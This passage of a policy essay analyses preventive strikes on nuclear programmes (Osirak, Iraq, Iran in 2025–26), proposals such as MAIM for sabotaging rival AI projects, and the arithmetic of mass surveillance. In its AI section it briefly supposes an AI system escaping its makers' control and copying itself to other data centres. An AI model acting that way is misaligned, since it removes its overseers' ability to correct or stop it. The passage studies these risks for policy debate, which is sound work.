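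Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, disputes this. The answer depends largely on how much plutonium the reactor could have made, and estimates vary greatly. The last column below shows eight kilograms, the IAEA's figure for one bomb, divided by each estimate.

| Estimate by | Plutonium per year | Time to make 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 8 years |
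| Iraq | 2 kg | 4 years |
| France | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israel | 8 kg | 1 year |
| Tamsett | 25 kg | 4 months |

Iraq would also have had to make the plutonium without anyone noticing. Reiter reports that producing enough for one weapon would have required moving highly radioactive uranium rods, weighing up to 20 kilograms each, in and out of a pool about 1,200 times while French technicians worked there. Making plutonium would also have used far more fuel than research did, and France could have stopped supplying it.

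After the raid, Saddam Hussein brought back the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him that Iraq needed a deterrent against Israel. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that inspectors could confirm the destruction of Osirak while Iraq worked elsewhere in secret. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse their plants.

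In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) reaches a more mixed conclusion from new Iraqi sources. The attack led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, but also forced it to take a slower and harder technical route. The programme was very inefficient, yet ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to make a bomb. In her Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, she adds that Iraq had meant to use Osirak to gain know-how rather than to make plutonium for weapons.

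Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer disagree about what the Israeli raid interrupted. Reiter writes that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979. If so, the raid enlarged an existing effort. But his source is a memoir by Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whom several people accuse of exaggeration, so Braut-Hegghammer's account may be more reliable. They agree that Iraq tried much harder to build a weapon after the raid.

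It is less certain that the raid caused all of this growth, because Iraq was at war with Iran from 1980 to 1988 and had other reasons to want a bomb. Iraq had no weapon in 1991, as Tamsett says, but Reiter argues that it would not have had one by then even without the raid, because its scientists had still not solved problems such as shaping the explosives that set off a bomb.

The raid probably delayed the plutonium route, which might never have produced a weapon under inspection, but it also led to a larger programme that nobody was inspecting. In 1990 Jafar expected to have enough enriched uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994. He was stopped by the war that followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and by the inspections after it. Israel could not have counted on either in 1981.

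Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the programme is. A state with only a research reactor may decide that rebuilding is not worth it, as Syria perhaps did. A state that can already make its own fissile material has people and institutions with a stake in continuing, and can rebuild faster. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis, but there are too few cases to confirm it.

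### A missed programme and a false alarm

Intelligence agencies underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes in 1991 and overestimated them in 2003. In 1991 the United States bombed Iraq for weeks but left some nuclear facilities untouched, partly because it did not know about them. In 2003 it invaded to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had.

The two errors were connected. After learning how much the bombing had missed, American analysts were reluctant to take a lack of evidence as a sign that there were no weapons. A dominant power that has overlooked a weapon once may likewise require less proof before its next attack.

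The war fought over this false alarm, and the violence that followed, killed about 4,500 American soldiers and at least 100,000 Iraqi civilians. In the extortion model, an attacker that strikes by mistake loses only what it spends on the operation, 30 out of a possible 1,000. Iraq gives reason to doubt that the loss would be so small when disarming a country means taking over its government. But the invasion did at least settle whether the weapons existed, whereas an air strike is cheaper but leaves the attacker unsure.

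### Iran, from June 2025

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than press coverage implied, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with it. They also thought an attack was unlikely to work, because Iran had spread its programme over many sites, might have others in secret, and had enough experts to rebuild. Israel and Iran first attacked each other directly in 2024, and the larger attack came in 2025.

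On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day but could not because Israel started bombing that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined on June 22, using bombs designed to penetrate deep underground. The fighting lasted twelve days in total. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating.

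Even without a nuclear weapon, Iran fired hundreds of ballistic missiles at Israel during those twelve days, killing about 30 people, and attacked an American air base in Qatar.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. They killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials, and bombed command centres, air defences, airfields and launch sites for missiles and drones. These targets went far beyond the nuclear programme and included much of what Iran could retaliate with.

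Iran could still retaliate after losing its enrichment plants, its leader and many of its launch sites, and it could seriously harm countries that had not decided to attack it. It took control of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries much of the world's traded oil and gas, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports. Fuel prices were high around the world. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) describes a drone attack in early June, during a fragile ceasefire, that heavily damaged a terminal at Kuwait's main airport, killed one person and wounded dozens.

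In mid-June 2026 the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum of agreements in principle to end the war. The head of the IAEA expected inspections to resume, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026), but Iran refused to let inspectors into the bombed sites. In August its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, demanded an agreed procedure for inspecting sites under wartime conditions before he would admit inspectors.

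### The missing uranium

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the bombing began in June 2025. Weapons usually need about 90%, but enriching uranium to 60% takes nearly all of the work needed to reach that level. The stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs at the agency's usual figure of 25 kilograms each.

Nobody outside Iran has verified the stock since. In June 2026 the IAEA reported that it could provide no information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium. Before the strikes, the agency could give the amount to a tenth of a kilogram.

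Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, that 265–287 kilograms of enriched uranium may be buried at Isfahan and up to 80 at the Fordo plant, with the rest probably at Natanz. Most of it is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, which people could move without large vehicles. American intelligence agencies reportedly believe that Iranians can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening.

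The inspectors also do not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is, or whether it contains any nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network there that was targeted in 2025. If the plant survived, Iran may have somewhere to enrich the uranium further, but no public evidence shows that it has done so.

In November 2026 the IAEA told its members that Iran would not discuss resuming inspections while President Trump was openly threatening more attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities. According to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran also said it was firmly committed to inspections once legal and practical conditions allowed them. It complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, and asked the agency to keep what it learned confidential. Since June 2025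 inspectors had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

The United States, Britain, France and Germany answered at a meeting of the IAEA's board on November 19, accusing Iran of "stonewalling." They said that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out, that they had long been ready to return, and that the agency had lost track of the uranium for a year and a half.

These statements do not really contradict each other. Inspectors could probably enter the sites safely, as the four governments said, but their reports could also help someone choose the next targets, as Iran fears. This is the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, except that here it arises after an attack. Iran may also be using the threat as an excuse to hide something. An outsider cannot easily tell these motives apart, and the attack has made the innocent explanation more believable.

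Diplomacy continued through November. *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) reports that Trump called new attacks "highly unlikely" if the talks made progress. Iran refused to send its uranium abroad, according to *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country* (International Business Times, 2026). Later that month Eslami ruled out inspections as long as the IAEA declined to condemn the strikes. In early December, *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (Press TV, 2026), an Iranian state media report, reported him saying that Iran's own experts would rebuild the damaged plants.

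Defenders of the strikes can point out that Iran has no known nuclear weapon and has lost the plants it would most easily have used to make one. Officials and nuclear experts agree that the attacks slowed the programme significantly but did not end it. Ellie Geranmayeh, an Iran specialist at the European Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the capability is "largely still there". How long the strikes delayed the programme depends on the uranium and the new plant, which the strikes made the hardest things to check.

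### Finding, destroying and starting again

In all of these attacks, destroying buildings was much easier than learning which ones mattered. Suppose a dominant power has an 80% chance of finding everything important and a 99% chance of destroying what it finds, which gives it about a 79% chance of success overall. Perfect weapons would raise this only to 80%, while a 95% chance of finding everything would raise it to 94%. In the extortion model, an attack had to succeed 86% of the time to cost less than paying.

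AI might improve the search considerably by comparing more satellite images, purchases and intercepted messages than any human staff could review. It would help less in finding a cylinder that was moved through a tunnel before surveillance began.

Equipment is also the easiest part of a programme to destroy. Israel killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, but in twenty years of enriching uranium Iran has trained many others and written down what they know. Fissile material can survive an explosion that wrecks the surrounding plant. A surviving pathogen sample would be worse than surviving uranium, which Iran cannot turn into a weapon without working centrifuges.

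An attacker that leaves knowledge and material behind should expect to attack again. The Allies needed several attempts to deal with a single heavy water plant in occupied Norway. Commandos failed in 1942, bombers set production back by a few months in November 1943, and saboteurs sank the ferry carrying the remaining heavy water in 1944. The second attack on Iran came eight months after the first.

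The extortion model assumed that a successful attack removes the weapon permanently. If the target can rebuild in *T* years and the dominant power attacks again each time, the total cost in today's terms is

*C*/(1 − δ^*T*)

where *C* is the expected cost of one attack, including retaliation. With the model's figures of 80 for *C* and 0.95 for the discount factor δ, an attack that buys ten years leads to a total cost of about 199, twice the 100 that paying would cost. If each attack buys only two years, the total is about 820. Attacking costs less than paying only if each attack buys more than about 31 years.

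This overstates the case for attacking by assuming that every attack is as likely to succeed as the first. Iraq dispersed and hid its programme after the 1981 raid, and Reiter thinks that Iran and North Korea learned from it to do the same. It also understates the case for attacking, because a government may fall or lose interest before it finishes rebuilding, as may have happened in Syria. An attacker that could destroy the target's other means of retaliation would also suffer less retaliation each time. In Iran that meant bombing airfields, air defences and command centres as well as nuclear plants, and it still was not enough to keep the Strait of Hormuz open.

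## Sabotaging or striking rival AI projects

An advanced AI project, like a nuclear programme, depends on large, expensive buildings that an enemy could find and destroy. A leading power might most want to destroy a project aimed at superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. The case for such an attack rests almost entirely on theory and on comparisons with nuclear weapons.

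### Why both leaders and followers might strike

A leading power has several reasons to fear a rival's AI project. The finished system could design pathogens or cyberweapons. It could end the leader's superiority, and therefore its ability to disarm others. It could also escape its makers' control, which would endanger the leader even if the makers were friendly. Attacking a data centre would probably help against an escaping system only if the attack came before the system copied itself elsewhere.

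States that are behind have the same reasons to attack the leader, and would also fear being dominated. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that some analysts worry AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run an impenetrable missile defence. Either would remove the rival's nuclear deterrent. Fearon doubts that this would work, but Rendall and colleagues point out that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis.

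The leader could promise to use its AI peacefully, but it would struggle to make that promise credible. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that such a promise from America would not reassure Russia. They think a country with a weak AI programme might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

Governments show little sign of being close to acting on such fears. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr interprets most reports on China as showing that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not expect a sudden, profound disadvantage. But *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, recommends that American policymakers rehearse a possible intervention against a Chinese AGI project, including when and how to intervene.

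### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states could turn these fears into a system of deterrence, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each major power would threaten to disable any rival project that seemed about to give one state an unbeatable lead or to slip out of control. If the threats were believable, no state would attempt such a project.

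Hendrycks and Khoja most want MAIM to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. They think this is the most plausible way for a state to turn a lead of a few months into dominance, and also a plausible way for it to lose control. MAIM is not meant to deter AI development in general.

The threatened responses would escalate, starting with espionage, which states already practise. States could then secretly degrade a training run, for instance by tampering with the model, or launch cyberattacks on data centres. The most severe step would be to physically destroy data centres, power supplies or chip factories. By starting with milder steps, a state can show that it is alarmed and willing to go further before it kills anyone.

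Barnett and Scher think an arrangement like this may arise by default. They write that it will be stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and is able to sabotage it. Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to discuss their red lines, allow some verification, and avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals take it as a drastic escalation.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a state threatens to stop a rival's project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja infer from this that MAIM can work even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. They call it preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, although most of it would be preventive, since an unfinished AI system is not about to attack anyone. The Iranian case is not entirely encouraging, because the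 bombing left inspectors unable to find the uranium.

### Sabotage without mutual vulnerability

MAIM assumes that rivals such as the United States and China can disable each other's AI projects, so each has to restrain itself as well as the other. Preventive disarmament by a dominant power assumes that the others mostly cannot hurt that power, so it could continue its own project while destroying theirs. This is close to what General Groves wanted for atomic weapons in 1946.

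If MAIM worked, no state would become dominant through AI, so it is a policy for the period before a dominant power exists. Evidence that MAIM would be stable does not show that one-sided disarmament would be, because mutual vulnerability restrains both sides under MAIM, while only its own institutions or goodwill could restrain a dominant power.

The difference is smaller in practice if the rival has nuclear weapons. A state whose AI is years behind might still destroy several of the dominant power's cities after losing its data centres. The chance of retaliation, *r* in the extortion model, could therefore remain high even if the attack on the AI project were certain to succeed.

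### What raises or lowers the pressure to attack

Burdette and Demelash, writing for the research organisation RAND, offer the most developed account of when states might attack an AI project. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) quotes the four variables in their framework from a later version of the study: the expected shift in the balance of power, the effectiveness of preventive action, its cost, and how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems.

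| Variable | Raises the pressure | Lowers the pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | AI brings explosive growth and a decisive, lasting military lead | AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces |
| Effectiveness of an attack | Progress depends on a few vulnerable data centres | Data centres are dispersed, hardened and duplicated |
| Cost of an attack | The attacker expects a limited conflict | The attacker expects a general war |
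| Inevitability of conflict | The rival seems sure to attack or make excessive demands later | The rival seems likely to leave others alone |

The first variable depends on speed and duration as well as size. A state that expects to copy a rival's advance within a year can accept being behind until then. But if the leader can use its AI to build better AI and turn the results into weapons before anyone catches up, the state behind may conclude that it has one chance to act.

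An attacker has a target if progress in AI requires enormous data centres, but bombing may achieve little if progress comes mainly from better algorithms. Burdette and Demelash recommend that a state relying on very large computing projects spread them over several protected sites, so that an attack on a few sites would not stop the work.

A state considering an attack has to account for the victim's response. Stopping a rival's project is pointless if the state loses its cities in the resulting war. Burdette and Demelash think leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they believed both that a rival's AI would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and that they could prevent this without starting a general war. Nuclear weapons make the second belief hard to hold.

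The first three variables resemble the terms in Powell's condition for preventive war, which compares the size of a power shift with the cost of fighting. The fourth adds a judgement about what the rival would do with its power. Britain has not considered attacking the United States over its AI projects, though those projects could greatly shift the balance of power between the two countries.

Burdette and Demelash think war is unlikely overall, but their three scenarios suggest that a state would be more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. This is probably partly because a state with a monopoly would have better weapons and a weaker opponent, so it would lose less by attacking and be more likely to succeed. No state has had a monopoly on AGI, so this conclusion is a judgement about imagined cases.

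All four variables concern what leaders believe. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports crisis exercises in which participants who thought the first state to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive American response. That response would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. An exercise is weak evidence of what officials would do with real lives at risk, but the result fits the framework. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out that telling leaders how powerful AI may become helps them prepare, but may also make them more willing to attack.

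### The Manhattan Trap

Some Americans want a national project, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to build superintelligence before China does. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the premises for the sake of argument and try to show that they count against the proposal.

One premise is that the first state to build superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. That requires the system to improve military power too abruptly for others to keep up, and to defeat their nuclear deterrents. The other premise is that states understand this and act rationally to protect their own survival. But then China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and might risk war to stop it.

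Katzke and Futerman see only a few ways for a racing state to avoid this danger. Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, but that contradicts the second premise. The state might keep the project secret, but a project of the necessary size would be very hard to hide. Or its rivals might expect to win the race themselves, in which case the state cannot count on winning.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival might attack the United States even though it has thousands of nuclear warheads, because the attack could be limited to cyberattacks, conventional weapons or perhaps small nuclear weapons. The United States would want to avoid a full nuclear war, so its retaliation would be uncertain, while the premises make defeat by superintelligence close to certain. This is plausible for a cyberattack, but much less so for nuclear strikes on American soil, which an attacker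 could hardly expect to keep limited.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it were confident that the other would too. The table shows illustrative payoffs for one state.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If the state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Holding back is better when *p* is above one half. Inspections that raised each side's confidence past that point could end the race. If racing alone were worth 4 instead of 2, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The state would do better to race whatever its rival did, so more confidence in the rival would not change its choice.

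So the conclusion depends on whether winning the race alone is worse than not racing. Katzke and Futerman think it is, because the winner risks war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy. A government that expected to avoid all three would disagree. An already dominant power would also have less to fear from war, so under this argument it would have less reason to hold back than the United States or China has today.

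Inspection might not remove the danger either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race, identifies a "suicide region" in which competitors deploy AI as fast as possible, even though they expect to lose on average by doing so, because the winner takes nearly everything and waiting has little value. In the model, verification slows the race during development but adds instability near the end, when one competitor might break out. Sharing enough of the winner's gains with the others eliminates the region.

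### Can rivals see the danger coming?

Attacking at the right moment requires knowing how far a rival has progressed. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of a system's capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. CNAS warns that AGI may not arrive at a distinct or observable moment. Even an accurate count of a rival's chips would not show what its next model will be able to do.

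Soon after MAIM was published, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argued that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, because neither could tell when the critical moment had come. A mistaken report could start a war, as happened in 2003 with reports of Iraqi weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would push states towards early attacks whether or not anyone adopted MAIM, and that MAIM at least encourages states to share information and start with mild measures. They also think spies can learn a good deal, because security at most AI laboratories is lax.

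The danger comes largely from the race itself. But a government that has publicly promised to attack may feel bound to act on evidence it would otherwise have ignored. And if laboratories tighten security against theft, rivals will see less of what they are doing.

### Where is the red line?

Nuclear deterrence has a fairly clear trigger, a nuclear attack. Wildeford and Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM has nothing comparable. David Abecassis makes a related objection in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM*, where he tests the proposal against established conditions for deterrence, including a clearly communicated red line that triggers the response. He also argues that an intelligence recursion could take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to react.

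Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully autonomous AI research is a specific enough line, and that in most projections it would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have suggested they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

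The grid is a poor comparison, because everyone would notice a blackout. A state enforcing MAIM would have to judge what was happening inside a laboratory, where people may hand over research to AI systems gradually. Rendall and colleagues think this handover is arguably already in an early stage, since AI agents now do much of the programming in AI development. If a laboratory's staff still approve each experiment but reject almost none, the laboratory and a rival could reasonably disagree about whether it has crossed the line.

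### How much would an attack destroy?

Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise that the most important targets are vulnerable, because leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres whose size and heat make them hard to put underground. They also think powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

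An attacker does not need to hit every target. If it destroys 80% of a project's computing power, and the rest works as efficiently as before, a training run that would have taken six months takes two and a half years. But algorithms survive the loss of hardware, as nuclear knowledge does in Iran, and researchers can go on improving them. Suppose that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year. The project could then do as much with its remaining fifth of the chips after about 18 months, because

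log 5 / log 3 ≈ 1.5 years

even if it never replaced a single chip. Copies of the model's weights in another building would also survive, so the attack would delay the next model without removing the current one.

Hendrycks and Khoja can accept a temporary delay, because they want MAIM to hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can build a more verifiable system. A delay of 18 months is useful if diplomats use the time, and an attacker could strike again. A dominant power that wanted permanent disarmament would need repeated attacks, like those on Iran, or control of the chip supply.

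If an AI project could resist cyberattack, its rivals would have fewer mild ways to show their alarm and might have to choose between doing nothing and bombing another great power.

### Would the threat deter anyone?

Rehman and colleagues observe that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as a state whose project is sabotaged. Suppose superintelligence is worth 1,000 to a state and the project costs 100. If rivals have a chance *m* of wrecking the project before it succeeds, racing is worth

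(1 − *m*) × 1,000 − 100

which is positive unless *m* is above 90%. If sabotage also costs the state a further 500, for example because the attack destroys power plants, the threshold falls to 60%. The threat therefore has to be either very reliable or much more destructive than the loss of the project. The calculation ignores the danger of losing control of the finished system, and a state that takes this danger seriously would need less deterring.

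Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it protected its project and refused to negotiate, its rivals would at least know its intentions.

Mazarr also argues that a state that reached superintelligence before rivals attacked its project could block any attack, so the threat of attack gives it a reason to hurry. If he is right, MAIM is weakest against the state closest to superintelligence.

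### Riding out the transition

RAND researchers have also proposed protecting a state against its rivals' AI instead of stopping those rivals from building it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces as those forces change. The strategy draws on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Its priority is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to keep as many long-term options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow anyone down.

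Mazarr's separate proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, gives more detail on what resilience might involve. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely and keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind. They would also hide, disperse and harden their computing, and prepare the rest of society for cyberattacks and other disasters. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough.

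MAIM and these proposals give opposite advice about data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja want projects to stay visible and vulnerable, so that nobody dares to bid for dominance. Mazarr thinks this reverses the lesson of the Cold War. He believes peace depended on forces that could survive a first strike, which left neither side anything to gain by attacking.

The disagreement depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps and unevenly across fields, with advantages that often take years to become usable. A state could then adapt to each advance and would never face a single moment when it had to attack or submit. If one project could leap ahead within months, resilience might be too slow and would not help keep that project under control.

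A dominant power might want its rivals' data centres to stay vulnerable while it protected its own. Its rivals would have good reason to copy the Rideout strategy, and each data centre they hid or buried would make disarming them harder. But resilience also helps the dominant power, because better cyber defences and faster recovery from disasters reduce the harm that any threatener can do, including one whose AI project it never found.

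## Watching whole populations

A rival's data centre is large enough for a satellite to see, but the eleven people with the pathogen may need only a room, some ordinary equipment and supplies that thousands of honest biologists also buy. A dominant power that wants to stop such groups without knowing who they are could try the preventive policing that Bostrom describes and watch everybody. Its success would depend largely on how often the system misses plotters and how often it accuses innocent people.

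### How the High-tech Panopticon would work

The original Panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every cell. In the version Bostrom imagines, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and cameras that point in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. AI systems classify what the wearer is doing as the recording arrives, using hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. If something looks suspicious, they pass the video and sound to an officer at a monitoring station.

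The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or can send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. If the wearer ignores repeated warnings to stop, the police may arrest them. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, including most buildings and vehicles. Encryption would not protect a plotter, because the cameras could see what people typed and read.

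Bostrom includes some protections for privacy. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them, and the officers are also under observation. In a note he suggests sending each suspicious recording, with the wearer's identity removed, to 100 randomly chosen citizens. The authorities would see it only if at least ten of the citizens thought it needed investigation. He gave the tag an Orwellian name to remind readers of everything such a system could do.

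He says less about everyday failures. A broken tag would look much like one a plotter had disabled. If each tag failed once every five years, about 4.5 million would fail every day, and somebody would have to check on each wearer quickly enough to stop a plotter from acting while unmonitored.

### What it would cost

Bostrom calculated in 2019 that the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world output if it cost about $140 per person a year. The table shows the same calculation with output figures from the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026). Purchasing power parity adjusts for the lower prices of many things in poor countries.

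| Year | World population | Yearly cost | Share of output at market exchange rates | Share at purchasing power parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7.8 billion | $1.09 trillion | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 2026 | 8.2 billion | $1.15 trillion | 0.9% | 0.5% |

The claim was true in 2019 only at purchasing power parity, but it is now true at market exchange rates too. Market rates are probably the better guide to the cost of cameras and computing, which countries buy at world prices, while purchasing power parity is probably better for the cost of local staff.

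But the $140 is an assumption about future prices. It comes to 1.6 cents per person per hour, which has to cover the tag, the data transmission, the storage, the AI and the officers. Keeping one officer on duty for every 1,000 people would require about 34 million officers, since staffing one desk day and night takes just over four people working 40 hours a week. If they earned the world's average output per head, about $15,400, their pay would use almost half the budget.

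Bostrom thinks the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many crimes, but that would not help every country equally. In a country with output of $1,000 per person, $140 per person is 14% of output, so a dominant power would have to pay for much of the world's surveillance.

### Finding one plotter in a million

Suppose one person in a million is a plotter, which is roughly Bostrom's guess at the share of people whom no punishment would deter. A world of 8.2 billion people then contains 8,200 plotters. A system that detects 99% of them catches 8,118 and misses 82. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent people, that is 8.2 million people, or about 1,000 for each plotter it catches.

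The number of innocent people flagged for each plotter caught is approximately

*f* / (π*d*)

where *f* is the false alarm rate, *d* is the detection rate and π is the share of plotters in the population. Improving the detection rate from 99% to 100% lowers this number only from 1,010 to 1,000. Cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth cuts it to a tenth.

Bostrom expects that if easily made nuclear weapons had already destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. To reach that ratio, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.01%. The authorities would then imprison about 820,000 innocent people and still miss 82 plotters, which is far too many if a single release of a pathogen could cause a catastrophe.

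These figures are for a system that checks each person once, but a tag checks its wearer continuously, so its false alarm rate means little without the period it covers. If the rate is 0.1% a day and each day's errors are independent, about 31% of innocent people, or 2.5 billion, will set off at least one false alarm in a year.

An operator could measure the false alarm rate fairly easily, because almost everyone is innocent, but the detection rate is much harder to establish. To be 95% confident that a system catches at least 99% of plotters, testers would have to try it on about 300 of them without a miss, and nobody has a sample of 300 people who really intended to start a pandemic. Actors could stand in for plotters, but they might be easier to catch than real ones, who would have studied the system and would try to look ordinary.

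Groups are easier to catch than individuals. If surveillance had a 20% chance of noticing each of the eleven people, and these chances were independent, it would have a 91% chance of noticing at least one of them, while somebody working alone would escape notice 80% of the time.

### When a second check helps

Doctors who screen healthy people for a rare disease have the same problem with false alarms, and they usually respond with a second test. If surveillance adds a second check that is as accurate as the first, and its errors are independent, only about 8,200 innocent people fail both, or about one for each plotter caught. But a plotter now escapes by passing either check, so the number missed rises from 82 to 163.

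It is difficult to make the checks independent, because any system that searches for the same signs will flag a virologist who handles dangerous samples or a novelist researching a plot about bioterrorism. If a tenth of the people the first check wrongly flags are like this, about 827,000 innocent people fail both checks, and further checks of the same kind will not clear most of them.

| System | Innocent people flagged | Plotters missed | Innocent people per plotter caught |
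|---|---|---|---|
| One check, 0.1% false alarms | 8.2 million | 82 | 1,010 |
| One check, 0.01% false alarms | 820,000 | 82 | 101 |
| Two checks, independent errors | 8,200 | 163 | 1 |
| Two checks, a tenth of false alarms shared | 827,000 | 163 | 103 |

The police could instead act whenever either check raises an alarm. If the two checks' errors are independent, on average fewer than one of the 8,200 plotters would pass both, though there would be 16.4 million false alarms. But if half of the 82 who pass the first check do so because they know how to avoid attention, about 41 will still escape.

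Checks help most when they rely on different kinds of evidence. A neck camera and a swab from a laboratory bench are unlikely to fail for the same reason, but two AI models trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes. An officer who sees only the clips that a model has marked as suspicious may well repeat that model's mistakes too.

### What bulk telephone records achieved

No government has built anything like the High-tech Panopticon, but from late 2001 the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of most Americans' telephone calls. The records showed which numbers called each other, when and for how long, but not what people said. The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about it.

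Before an analyst could search the records, one of 22 officials had to find a reasonable suspicion that a particular number was connected with terrorism. The analyst could then look up every number that had been in contact with it, every number in contact with those, and so on for three steps. If each telephone had been in contact with 100 others, and none of these contacts overlapped, a single search could reach about a million telephones.

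The best evidence on whether this worked is the *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to classified briefings and documents. The board concluded that the programme had shown "minimal value" in protecting the country from terrorism. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation, and none at all in which they had directly helped to uncover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack. In seven years they had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect. He was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway.

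The records gave investigators more leads on people they already suspected and helped to show that some foreign plots had no connection with the United States. The board thought the leads largely duplicated what the FBI was collecting on its own.

This is strong evidence about the telephone programme but weaker evidence about the Panopticon, which would record what people do and say and search for strangers without starting from a suspect. Attacks are rare, so even a useful system might go for years without a clear success, and nobody can count the plots abandoned for fear of the NSA. Still, the programme's supporters had seven years of secret results to draw on, and the board saw all the material it asked for. A dominant power should not assume that collecting everything will reveal people it has no other reason to suspect.

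### What language models change

An agency with records on everybody still has to make sense of them. Until recently this took either structured data or a lot of skilled human work, so most people had some protection because nobody would spend hours investigating them. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of that protection remains.

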